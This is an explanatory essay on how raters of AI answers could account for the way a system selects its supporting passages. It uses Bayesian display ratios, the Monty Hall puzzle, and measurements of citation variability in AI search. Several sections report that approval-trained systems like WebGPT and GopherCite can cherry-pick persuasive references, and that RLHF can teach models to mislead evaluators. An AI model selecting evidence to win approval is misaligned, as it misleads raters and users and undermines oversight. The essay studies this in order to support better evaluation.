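# How human evaluators could learn the rule by which an AI selects its evidence

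## How raters judge answers backed by evidence the AI has chosen

Many AI systems that answer questions in prose first search for documents, then support the answer with passages from them. *Raters*, as the word is used here, are either paid contractors whose judgments of these answers feed back into training or users whose votes rank competing systems. A rater sees the answer and the passages printed with it, but seldom sees the passages the system found and left out, and seldom knows how it chose. The strength of the evidence depends on what was left out and why. Three passages that agree with the answer are strong evidence if the search found only those three, but rather weak evidence if it found ten and the system kept the three that agreed.

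### From a rater's choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text, which does little to teach it which of two fluent answers a person would prefer. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the standard recipe: a rater looks at two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, because comparisons are more consistent than scores. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict her choices. It gives each answer a number $r$, fitted so that

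$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If one answer scores a point higher than another, raters are expected to prefer it about 73% of the time. The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters, covering far more than people could read, and the developers adjust the language model until its answers score well.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same kind of comparison is also used to test finished systems. People are no longer the only source of such judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes training in which another AI model supplies the preferences or a program checks the answer against something external. But an AI judge that sees only the answer and its passages is in the same position as a human rater.

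### Why developers attached quotations

Checking a paragraph-long answer to a question such as why some words count as swear words takes research if the rater starts from scratch, and two raters who do the research separately may well disagree. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tried to spare raters that work in *WebGPT*. At OpenAI, they gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser that let it search Bing, follow links, scroll, and quote extracts from pages. The browser stored each extract with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the stored extracts. Raters then compared pairs of answers, each with its own references, producing about 21,500 comparisons.

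The reasoning was that a rater can judge whether sources support a claim much more easily than whether the claim is true. The procedure is also easier to specify, so raters agree more often and the training data contain less noise. The approach worked by the project's own measure. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the best version's answers to those written by people using the same browser.

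A few months later, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind introduced GopherCite in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They trained the 280-billion-parameter model to give an answer and one quotation, and restricted its output so that the quotation had to match the source word for word. Raters marked whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. The instructions defined support as evidence "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true."

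In one comparison from that work, the researchers paired the same reference answers from a standard question set with evidence picked in different ways. Raters found 83.5% of the answers plausible and supported when the evidence was a paragraph chosen by a human annotator, 51.3% when it was the sentence closest in wording to the question and answer, and 3.5% when it was a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article. Some selection is therefore necessary, because most of what a search returns is no use to a rater. It becomes a problem when a system selects evidence for agreement with its answer as well as for relevance to the question.

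An answer can also be supported by its evidence but false even when the AI has not chosen among conflicting sources. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the slogan as evidence.

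The format spread anyway. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) found a handful of research papers on such methods from 2021 and 2022, and 96 from 2024. *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) got these summaries for 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Most overviews cite sources. Among 3,481 overviews on medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) counted 327 with no source and an average of 8.5 sources in the rest.

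### The reward for convincing passages

Nakano and colleagues wrote that their own procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing," whether or not those references fairly reflect the evidence. They thought WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question was an early sign of this, and they expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more contentious questions.

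This can happen without any intent to deceive. The best version of WebGPT made 64 attempts at each question, and the reward model picked which one to show. Each attempt could use different pages and extracts. The reward model had learned to predict approval from the answer and its references, so an attempt that found persuasive references had an advantage over one that found a mixed set. A rater who read the chosen answer saw the references from that attempt, but nothing that the other 63 had found.

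GopherCite used the same method. On short factual questions, raters found 50.4% of its answers plausible and supported when they saw the model's first attempt, and 80.0% when they saw the one the reward model scored highest out of 64. Much of that gain is surely real improvement, since picking the best of many attempts also removes botched or irrelevant quotations. But the approval rate can't distinguish better answers from more persuasive evidence. The reward model couldn't either, because Menick and colleagues gave it only the selected quotation, without the surrounding documents, to match what a human user would see. They also list cherry-picking among the method's limits, giving the example of a study that seems convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it.

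The evidence on whether raters reward passages that ought not to persuade them is mixed and mostly indirect. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) gathered about 12,000 votes from users who compared two answers to their own questions. In a sample of 800 conversations, approval was associated with citations that supported the claim (a coefficient of 0.285) and almost as strongly with irrelevant citations (0.273), though something else about heavily cited answers may explain these correlations. By contrast, Hou and colleagues found that in 12,249 comparisons, researchers judging answers to scientific questions slightly preferred those with fewer citations, provided the citations came from more varied sources. Experts may be harder to impress with a long list of citations. These raters also had access to the cited sources, which lets a rater catch a bad citation but doesn't show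 her sources that the answer never cited.

*eTracer* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more relevant experiment, in which thirty people looked for statements that the source material contradicted. They caught 27.9% of the contradictions when given the plain documents, 23.4% when only the supporting sentences were marked, and 51.9% when both supporting and contradicting sentences were marked. In a group that small, the difference between the two lower figures could easily be chance, but marking only the supporting sentences brought no visible benefit. These participants also had the contradicting text available, which a rater looking at three chosen passages does not.

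Training on approval can mislead people in other ways too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that RLHF made evaluators approve of more answers without necessarily making the answers more correct, and that evaluators accepted more wrong answers than before. With a better reward, the trained models misled people far less often. This fits the WebGPT warning that systems learn to exploit the gap between what raters can see and what matters.

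### The candidate pool and the selection rule

The *candidate pool* is the set of all $N$ passages that the system retrieved and could have shown for one answer. For WebGPT's best version, the pool includes the extracts from all 64 attempts. The *shown passages* are the $K$ passages that the rater sees. The *selection rule* gives the probability that the system shows each possible set of passages, given the question, the pool and the facts. The definition includes the facts because a model may know something about the claim from its training, which may affect which passages it picks.

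*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "candidate pool" more broadly, for a set of documents fixed before the search begins, but its diagnosis of AI research agents also applies here. An agent that finds a supporting document early may search for more of the same and stop before it finds any counterevidence. Its report can then be misleading even if every citation is accurate, and readers can't tell from the report whether this happened.

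Write $q$ for the question, $C$ for the pool, $S$ for the shown passages and $\sigma(S \mid q, C, \cdot)$ for the selection rule. Bayes' rule for a rater who wants to know whether a claim is true is then

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid S)}{P(\text{false}\mid S)} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{\sum_C P(C\mid q,\text{true})\,\sigma(S\mid q,C,\text{true})}{\sum_C P(C\mid q,\text{false})\,\sigma(S\mid q,C,\text{false})}$$

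The last fraction is the *display ratio*, the probability that the system would show these passages if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it would show them if the claim is false. Each sum runs over all the pools that the search might have returned. The rater needs both $P(C \mid q, \cdot)$, which reflects the passages' content, and $\sigma$, which describes how the system chooses.

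A rater who gives no thought to selection in effect treats the shown passages as a random draw from the pool. Call this the *face-value reading*. For a truly random draw it is correct, because the chance of picking any particular passages is then the same whether the claim is true or false, and it cancels. (Coarsening at random is the statisticians' name for the general condition under which a person may ignore why she was told something.)

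Now suppose the rater gives a claim a prior probability of 0.5. Each passage in the pool independently supports the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. She sees three passages, and all three support the claim.

Suppose first that the search returned only those three passages. The probability that all three support the claim is $0.6^3 = 0.216$ if the claim is true and $0.3^3 = 0.027$ if it is false. The display ratio is therefore 8, and her probability that the claim is true should rise from 0.5 to $8/9$, or about 0.889.

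Suppose instead that the search returned ten passages and the system shows the three most supportive, choosing at random where there are ties. She sees three supporting passages whenever at least three of the ten support the claim, which has probability 0.988 if the claim is true and 0.617 if it is false. The display ratio falls to 1.60, and her probability that the claim is true should be 0.615.

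| | Three passages found, all shown | Ten found, the three most supportive shown |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this display if the claim is true | 0.216 | 0.988 |
| Chance of this display if the claim is false | 0.027 | 0.617 |
| Display ratio | 8 | 1.60 |
| Probability that the claim is true | 0.889 | 0.615 |

Suppose an AI shows a rater the three most supportive of ten passages, and all three support the claim. A rater who assumes the AI found only those three will expect about one such claim in nine to be false, but more than a third are. A false claim gets three supporting passages 2.7% of the time when the AI finds only three, and 61.7% of the time when it can choose three from ten. Training on rater approval would therefore encourage a system to search more widely while still showing only three passages, if raters reward unanimous support.

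Under the pick-the-best rule, a rater learns much more when the system fails to find enough support than when it succeeds. If a system with ten passages to choose from can't produce three that support its claim, the rater's probability that the claim is true should drop to about 0.03, because this failure is rare for true claims and common for false ones. The exact posteriors are only illustrative, since real passages aren't independent (web pages copy one another) and raters aren't given the figures 0.6 and 0.3.

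Experiments on selection neglect, the tendency to judge selected evidence as if nobody had selected it, address whether people would correct for selection if they knew the rule. But a rater cannot correct for it at all unless she knows something about the rule. Here the two displays are identical. The three passages can have the same wording and come from the same pages, and each can be quoted accurately and truly support the claim, so checking them one by one would reveal no fault in either case. Yet her probability should be 0.889 in one case and 0.615 in the other, so she needs some other way to find out which case she is in.

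## What a rater must know about the selection rule to update correctly

To decide between 0.889 and 0.615, a rater needs the display ratio for the three passages in front of her, not a full account of how the system picks passages. Even a rough value helps. She can't work out the ratio from the passages alone, because it depends on what the system would have shown her if the facts had been different.

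### Hearing a fact and hearing someone choose to say it

In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but can leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is real evidence because boxes with diamonds have blue stamps more often than empty ones. But if there are enough such signs to pick from, a listener who takes each one at face value will end up believing whatever the arguer wants.

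Yudkowsky's simpler version uses a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with even odds between the two. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favors heads? It depends on how the speaker chose what to report:

- If he picked those three flip numbers before tossing, the report favors the heads-biased coin by 8 to 1, and the probability is 0.889.
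- If he names three heads at random whenever there are at least three, the probability is 0.587.
- If he reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 0.059.

The sentence is the same and true each time. The listener has to update on the fact that a speaker using a certain procedure said it, which is different from updating on the three heads.

Yudkowsky also warns against using this as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Selected evidence is usually still worth something, because it is harder to make a convincing case for a false claim than for a true one (dkl9, 2023, *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*). This is why the best three of ten passages still move the rater from 0.5 to 0.615. How far she should move depends on how much harder it would have been to find three such passages for a false claim.

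### Why the ratio is enough

A pool of ten passages contains 120 possible sets of three. A complete selection rule gives the probability of choosing each set from every pool the search might return, and these probabilities may depend on whether the claim is true. The rater needs only the ratio between the total probability of seeing the chosen set if the claim is true and the total if it is false, so any factor common to both totals cancels.

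Suppose the system that shows the best three of ten passages also tosses a coin and shows no evidence half the time. The probability of seeing three supporting passages falls from 0.988 to 0.494 for a true claim and from 0.617 to 0.309 for a false one. The ratio is still 1.60, so the rater doesn't need to know about the coin. She also doesn't need to know whether the system prefers short passages among those that support its answer, provided length is unrelated to truth. And she can ignore what the system does with displays she hasn't seen.

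A habit that looks equally harmless can matter a great deal if it depends on whether the claim is true. Suppose the system's training gives it some information about the claim, and it declines to answer 90% of the time when the claim is false but never when it is true. The display ratio rises to 16, and the same three passages now justify a probability of 0.941 that the claim is true.

### Monty Hall

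*Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, uses the best-known example of this problem, the Monty Hall puzzle, to show where the face-value reading fails. A car is behind one of three doors, and a goat is behind each of the others. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3, reveals a goat, and offers to let her switch to door 2.

Grünwald and Halpern describe two ways to set up the calculation. What they call the naive space lists only the three places where the car might be. Crossing out door 3 leaves two equally likely doors, so there seems to be no reason to switch. The sophisticated space also lists what the host does. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3, and if it is behind door 3, he has to open door 2. If it is behind door 1, he can open either. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that he then opens door 3. After he opens door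 3,

$$P(\text{car behind door 1}) = \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}$$

If the host chooses at random, $\alpha$ is 1/2, the contestant's own door has a probability of 1/3, and switching doubles her chances. If he always opens door 3 when he can, $\alpha$ is 1, her door has a probability of 1/2, and the naive answer is right. If he avoids door 3 whenever he can, $\alpha$ is 0 and the car must be behind door 2. $\alpha$ is all she needs to know about the host, because the display ratio for door 2 against door 1 is $1/\alpha$.

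The advice to switch doors in the Monty Hall problem assumes that the host always opens a door with a goat behind it. Yudkowsky adds a host who offers the switch only to contestants who have picked the right door, so a contestant who gets the offer should certainly stay. She sees the same thing whichever rule the host follows.

### When the face-value reading is safe

A listener may ignore why she was told something if *coarsening at random* holds. Let $U$ be the set of possible worlds that fit what she was told. The condition is that

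$$P(\text{told } U \mid w) = P(\text{told } U \mid w') \quad \text{for all possible worlds } w, w' \text{ in } U$$

In other words, she was equally likely to be told this in every world where it is true. The Monty Hall problem does not meet this condition, because the host opens door 3 with probability 1 if the car is behind door 2, but only with probability $\alpha$ if it is behind door 1.

Each possible world a rater considers specifies whether the claim is true and what every passage in the pool says. Suppose she sees passages 2, 5 and 9 from a pool of ten, and all three support the claim. The condition requires the system to be equally likely to show those three whatever the other seven say, and whether or not the claim is true. A random draw meets the condition because every set of three has a probability of 1/120 in every world, and the display ratio is then 8. A system that shows the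 most supportive passages does not meet it, because it is certain to show those three if no others support the claim but has a 1/120 chance of showing them if all ten do.

A rater can safely take the evidence at face value if the system shows everything it found, picks passages at random, or follows an order fixed before it reads them. Ranking by relevance is also safe if relevance is unrelated to which side a passage takes, but that is doubtful when the system uses its draft answer to search.

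An agent can also stop early safely if it shows everything it read. Suppose it reads passages one at a time until it has three that support the claim. If it read five, the two that don't support the claim reduce the display ratio from 8 to 2.61, and the rater's probability should be 0.723. She needs no further correction for the stopping rule, because she can see all the passages that led the agent to stop. If the agent shows only the three supporting passages, the display may be worthless, because an agent with an unlimited supply of passages will always find three, whether the claim is true or false.

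Grünwald and Halpern found that the condition holds rather rarely. It is guaranteed only when the possible messages don't overlap, meaning that no world could produce two different ones. If there are exactly two possible messages and each is sometimes sent, the condition can hold for both only when their overlap has probability 0 or 1. In Monty Hall, the messages overlap when the car is behind door 1, which has probability 1/3, so no host can make the naive answer right for both doors.

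With more possible messages, the condition can hold in more ways, and Grünwald and Halpern give a procedure that produces all of these cases and no others. An experimenter picks an instrument at random, without regard to the state of the world, and reports its reading. She may discard a reading and draw again, but only if the overall chance of doing so is the same in every world. Sampling passages at random fits this procedure, unlike choosing them because they agree with an answer.

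A rater generally can't find out whether the condition holds by looking at many displays. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any pattern of messages is compatible with coarsening at random. If nearly every answer comes with three supporting passages, the system may be leaving out passages that don't support its answers, or nearly all the passages on the web may support them. A rater who already knew how often passages support true and false claims could tell the difference. In the running example, with half the claims true, random draws would give three supporting passages 12% of the time, and picking the best three of ten would give them 80% of the time. If she doesn't know how often passages support true and false claims, she needs to check some claims independently or see some of the omitted passages.

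Comparing several systems helps a rater only if they select evidence differently. Davis (2019) notes in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* that one person who reports mostly heads will stand out from everyone else, but that honest people whose selections all lean the same way are a more serious problem.

### Knowing part of the rule

A rater often knows only part of the rule. Suppose she knows that the system shows the three most supportive passages from a pool of between three and ten, but doesn't know the pool's exact size. Her probability that the claim is true should then lie between 0.615 and 0.889. If she knew the pool held five, it would be 0.807. If the pool might have been much larger, the lower limit drops to 0.509 for a pool of 20 and almost exactly 0.5 for a pool of 50, because even a false claim nearly always has three supporting passages in a pool that large.

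If she is willing to put odds on the possibilities, she gets a single number. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the system showed the whole pool of three and that it picked the best three of ten. Averaging the two probabilities would give 0.752, but that is wrong. She has to average the chances of the display first:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.216 + 0.5 \times 0.988}{0.5 \times 0.027 + 0.5 \times 0.617} \approx 1.87$$

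This gives the claim a probability of 0.651, much closer to the lower figure. Three supporting passages are common when the system picks the best of ten and fairly rare when it shows all it has, so seeing them is also evidence about the rule. The rater's probability that the system picked the best of ten should rise from 50% to about 87%. Even if she began 90% sure that she was seeing the whole pool, she should give the claim a probability of only 0.773.

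Hearing from the other side helps a rater less than one might expect, because the two sides together can still leave evidence out. Yudkowsky describes the theory behind courts, that two opposed arguers will between them bring out all the evidence. But suppose two systems search the same ten passages, and one shows three that support the claim while the other shows three that don't. The rater learns only that between three and seven of the ten support it. Since she hasn't seen the other four, her probability for the claim should be 0.571.

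### Updating without knowing the rule

A rater who can't put odds on the possible rules can work out her probability under every rule that fits what she knows, and keep the whole range. De Cooman and Zaffalon take this approach in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*. They start with a medical test that identifies a disease perfectly. Of the patients, 99% are healthy and test negative, and the rest are ill and test positive. One patient's result is missing. If the clinic loses only positive results, the patient is certainly ill, and if it loses only negative ones, the patient is certainly healthy. Someone who knows nothing about how results go missing therefore can't conclude that the patient is 99% likely to be healthy, or narrow the probability down at all.

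In Monty Hall, the same method gives the contestant's own door a probability between 0 and 1/2. Switching can't hurt her chances, but de Cooman and Zaffalon say she has no strict preference for it, because the host might choose in a way that makes the two unopened doors equally likely. If the host is also free to open no door, the range becomes 0 to 1. This is a problem for raters, because many AI systems can decline to answer or show no sources.

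De Cooman and Zaffalon derive a "conservative updating rule" for missing data. It assumes that, given the full data, which parts are hidden doesn't depend on the answer. The rater fills in the omitted passages in every possible way, works out her probability for each, and takes the lowest and highest. In the running example, her probability is lowest if none of the omitted passages support the claim and highest if they all do.

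| Passages in the pool | Probability if the system shows the best three | Lowest under any rule | Highest under any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| 5 | 0.807 | 0.723 | 0.970 |
| 6 | 0.762 | 0.599 | 0.985 |
| 7 | 0.719 | 0.460 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.615 | 0.137 | 0.999 |

If the pool held six passages or fewer, three supporting passages make the claim more likely than not, however the system chose them. With seven, that depends on how the system chose them. Pool size alone is therefore quite informative, at least when pools are small. With ten passages, the range of possible probabilities is so wide that the rater has learned almost nothing about the claim, even though she knows every quotation is accurate. If the system may also use its own knowledge of whether the claim is true, the range is 0 to 1 for any pool larger than three.

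With this method, learning more about the rule can narrow the range but never contradict it. The drawback is that a rater often can't tell which of two answers is better, and if she has to pick one anyway for training, her choice will be arbitrary.

Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Probability Updating*, look for a single number instead. They treat the update as a game against a quizmaster who never lies but chooses his messages to make the listener's predictions as bad as possible. Suppose the quizmaster rolls a fair die and can say only that the result is "1, 2, 3 or 4" or that it is "3, 4, 5 or 6". If he says "1, 2, 3 or 4", the face-value reading gives each of those numbers a probability of 1/4. The worst-case answer is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because he could have described a 3 or a 4 either way.

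A prediction's score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, so lower is better. The worst-case answer is guaranteed to average 1.33 whatever rule the speaker follows, while the face-value reading averages 1.39. Here the listener does better by allowing for selection, even without knowing the speaker's rule.

The guarantee protects a rater from being misled, but it can require her to ignore the evidence. A hostile system that has ten passages and knows whether the claim is true could show three, two, one or no supporting passages just as often for false claims as for true ones. The display would then carry no information about whether the claim is true, so the worst-case update leaves the rater's probability at 0.5.

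The worst-case answer can also depend on the method for scoring predictions. In a version of Monty Hall with one door split in two, the probability for the contestant's own door after one of the two possible messages is 0.33 under logarithmic scoring and 0.38 under squared-error scoring. The two methods give the same answer for many arrangements, including the original puzzle.

Van Ommen and colleagues acknowledge that senders rarely try to be as uninformative as possible. A company is more likely to want to look good. AI systems trained on approval probably behave similarly, because their training rewards convincing passages rather than confusing ones. Assuming that such a system shows the most supportive passages it found seems more accurate than assuming that it picks passages at random or tries to be uninformative, and it lets the rater still learn something from the evidence.

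### Demski's impossibility argument

So far the obstacle has been what the rater doesn't know. Abram Demski argued in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), one of the essays listed in LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence*, that there is also a limit on what any listener can compute. The argument concerns a listener who hears an endless series of statements. Demski claims that she can't have all of the following at once:

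- **A rich set of hypotheses.** She gives some probability to the speaker's reciting any list of statements that a computer program could generate.
- **Belief in the speaker's honesty.** She is certain of a statement once the speaker has made it, though he may leave things out.
- **Minimal consistency.** Her probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.
- **Computable beliefs.** A program could calculate her probabilities.

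The proof uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. One of her hypotheses is that the speaker will recite all the theorems of Peano arithmetic and nothing else. If he keeps reciting theorems, her probability for this hypothesis can rise above 1/2. She must then give every theorem a probability above 1/2, including those he hasn't reached, because she expects him to state them all eventually and believes what he states. By minimal consistency, she must give a probability below 1/2 to any statement that the axioms refute. A program that calculated her beliefs could therefore separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do this.

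The argument still holds if we object that she might be wrong about what the theorems are, because she can't consistently expect the speaker to deny a theorem while giving more than half her probability to a hypothesis under which he will assert it. Making her slightly less trusting changes little. If she considers anything he says 99% likely to be true, the argument still works once her probability for the hypothesis passes about 0.505.

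A better objection is that the trouble comes from requiring the listener to account now for everything an endless process will ever output, and has little to do with selection. Demski partly agreed. He replied that the standard Bayesian picture doesn't allow for consequences that a believer hasn't worked out yet, and that the result is more useful to research as a limit on theories of reasoning about mathematics.

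This argument has little bearing on raters of ordinary factual claims. If each of ten passages either supports a claim or doesn't, there are 1,024 possible pools, and a rater who treats the passages alike needs to consider only how many of the ten support the claim. A computer can find the display ratio immediately. The honesty assumption doesn't carry over either, because an accurate quotation shows that a web page contains a sentence, not that the sentence is true. The argument might matter more for a rater judging a long series of mathematical results from a system that chooses which ones to report.

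Most raters have trouble finding the inputs for a correct update. They need some idea of how many passages the system had to choose from, whether it favored those that agreed with its answer, and how often false claims have supporting evidence. The first two are facts about the system and may differ from one question to the next.

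## How AI systems find and choose passages, and how much the choice varies

An AI search system discards most passages that could bear on an answer before a rater sees anything, at steps she can't inspect. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviews 45 studies of AI search and splits the process into four steps: the system decides whether to search, retrieves pages, ranks them, and writes an answer with citations from the top-ranked pages. Each step's outcome can depend on the question, the user's location and history, the state of the web that day, and chance. A research agent, which searches many times before writing a long report, repeats retrieval and ranking until it decides to stop.

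### From the question to the citation

AI systems sometimes answer from what they learned in training, without searching. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, sent 4,706 queries to several systems. Google's AI Overviews typically gave nine links, while a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that could choose whether to search typically gave none. An answer produced without a search has no pool of candidate passages, so the rater has only the answer's text to work from.

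A model that does search writes its own queries, and the queries already select, because a page that no query matches never enters the pool. Take the running example's probabilities of support, 0.6 for a true claim and 0.3 for a false one, as the figures for a neutral query. Now suppose the system searches for "evidence that" the claim is true, and the pages it finds support the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. The system retrieves three passages, all three support the claim, and it shows all three. The display ratio is

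$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^3 \approx 1.42$$

and the rater's probability should be 0.587. That is lower than the 0.615 she would get from the best three of ten passages found with a neutral query, even though this system hid nothing it found. Showing the whole pool therefore justifies the face-value reading only if the rater also knows how the system searched.

A research agent's early queries have more influence than its later ones. *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent as a loop in which it writes a query based on the question and what it has found so far, receives pages, condenses them into notes, and updates its list of supported findings. A slanted first query can therefore slant the second. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) tested seven agents that received five documents per search. As a run went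 on, they found fewer new documents and returned more often to ones they had already seen. Their searches seemed to stay close to the relevant documents they had found early.

The developer can record every query, but outsiders see only the queries the product reports. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) could collect queries from ChatGPT and from Perplexity, an AI search engine, but not from Google's Gemini, which reported none.

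The search engine looks up each query in its index, a stored copy of part of the web. It can't return a page that is missing from the index or that the system isn't allowed to use. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries in December 2025. Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, although the other two services each returned them for at least 20 queries. All 21 publishers block Google's AI crawler in a file that anyone can read, so this is one of the few exclusions a rater could check. If these publishers are less likely than others to support false claims, excluding them makes it easier to find support for a false claim among the remaining sources.

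The system then ranks the pages, and only the highest-ranked ones reach the model. A rater can't reconstruct the list by typing the question into Google. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains AI Overviews consulted were missing from Google's ordinary top ten results, and 27% from the top hundred. For medical questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* found that the overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in the ordinary top five. The company that runs the search engine can see the full ranking, but Martinez notes that publishers generally can't, and neither can users.

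The model then reads the pages and discards most of what it reads. Zhai and colleagues point out that an agent can take different facts from the same page on different runs. Unless the product displays the agent's notes, only the developer can compare them with the pages.

The choice of citations is the only step raters can observe, even partly. In the comparison by Grossman and colleagues, AI Overviews cited an average of 9.2 sources, but the page displays three until the reader clicks to see the rest. Opening the rest can help raters spot poorly supported claims. Before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, an overview declared Paul the winner and cited several sources. Only one supported the claim, a post from a satirical sports account. Even a full list of citations doesn't show whether the model used those pages to reach its answer.

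### The same question asked again

Researchers usually compare two lists of sources by their *Jaccard overlap*, which is the number of sources the lists share divided by the number of distinct sources in both. This measure is easy to misread. Two lists of ten that share five sources have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33, even though half of each list also appears in the other.

Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, sent 32 consumer questions in German to four AI search services up to ten times each and compared answers given within 24 hours of each other. The average overlap in sources ranged from 0.32 for sporting goods to 0.43 for telecommunications, so roughly half to three fifths of a list reappeared on the next run. Overlap varied more between services, averaging 0.51 for Gemini, 0.32 for Google's AI Mode, 0.28 for Perplexity and 0.23 for ChatGPT. These figures exclude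 answers without citations, and only 42.2% of ChatGPT's answers cited sources.

This variation came mostly from the engines rather than from changes to the web pages. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent the same sets of 200 queries to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini, both daily and at ten-minute intervals, and found that the text of the cited pages stayed largely the same.

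Research agents can vary far more. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's research agent the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times in one day. The reports cited a median of 79 web addresses each, and the median overlap between two reports was just above 0.01, or about one or two shared addresses. The reports agreed somewhat more on the organizations, products and other entities they named, with a median overlap of 0.12. These results are weak evidence about agents in general because they come from one agent and one question. They may also understate how much evidence the reports shared, since two addresses can lead to the same evidence. Still, a rater with one of these reports sees just one of many very different source lists the agent could have produced for the same question.

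Lists of answers vary as well. In July 2026, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues sent each of 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. They chose questions that call for a list, such as product recommendations or warning signs of an illness. Across the 60,000 responses, two answers to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. They also found that the choice of sources depends partly on the search queries. Across 50 runs of one question, Perplexity usually kept to a single query, and the domains it displayed had an average overlap of 0.85. ChatGPT hardly ever kept to one query, and the domains it cited had an average overlap of 0.54. The comparison is loose, because they counted every source Perplexity displayed but only the sources ChatGPT cited. Even when two ChatGPT runs reported the same query, they cited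 the same domains only 36% of the time.

Perplexity's overlap was 0.85 here but 0.28 in the Swiss measurements, which also shows that readers can learn little about an engine from a single overlap figure. The two sets of measurements differed in their questions, the time between runs and how they counted sources.

### Where the chance comes in

The pool of passages can change each time a query is run, so a rater may not be able to learn about it from a single run. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) tested Reddit Answers, a service that answers questions from posts on the discussion site Reddit. They submitted 10,000 queries three times, about five hours apart. For queries taken from large communities, 41.8% of pairs of runs retrieved exactly the same posts, and the other pairs had a median overlap of 0.26. The two answers were nearly identical in 89.6%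 of the pairs with the same posts, but in only one of the 8,657 pairs with different posts. Almost all the variation in the answers therefore came from retrieval.

Other systems don't follow this pattern. Zhai and colleagues held the search results fixed and added randomness to one part of a research agent at a time. The agent's reports varied most when the randomness was in its reasoning about its notes or in its early steps. Combining several early queries and making the agent write its notes in a fixed format reduced the variation by 22% without making the answers less accurate. When the search is live, the search engine also adds variation. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training a research model, reports that the same query sent twice within a short time returned noticeably different results.

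In the answer lists that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected, runs that shared more source domains gave only slightly more similar answers. However, the researchers saw only the sources that the engines displayed, and the engines may have read others.

### Changing the wording, the place or the date

To find out whether a change of wording matters, it isn't enough to compare two answers, since they would probably have differed anyway. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues use a measure that subtracts the ordinary variation:

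$$P_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}(s_{AA} + s_{BB}) - s_{AB}$$

Here $s_{AA}$ is the average similarity between two runs under condition $A$, $s_{BB}$ is the same for condition $B$, and $s_{AB}$ is the average similarity between a run under $A$ and a run under $B$. The conditions compared were engines and countries. A value of zero means that switching conditions makes no more difference than asking again under the same condition.

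The table shows similar subtractions with figures from other work. Where there is only one set of reruns, that set is the baseline. All rows except the next-day one use *rank-biased overlap*, which also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to agreement near the top of the list.

| What changes | Source of the figures | Asked again | After the change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial rewording, AI Overviews | Grossman and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
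| Trivial rewording, Google Search | Grossman and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Trivial rewording, Gemini | Grossman and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Phone or desktop, AI Overviews | Grossman and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Another US city, AI Overviews | Grossman and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
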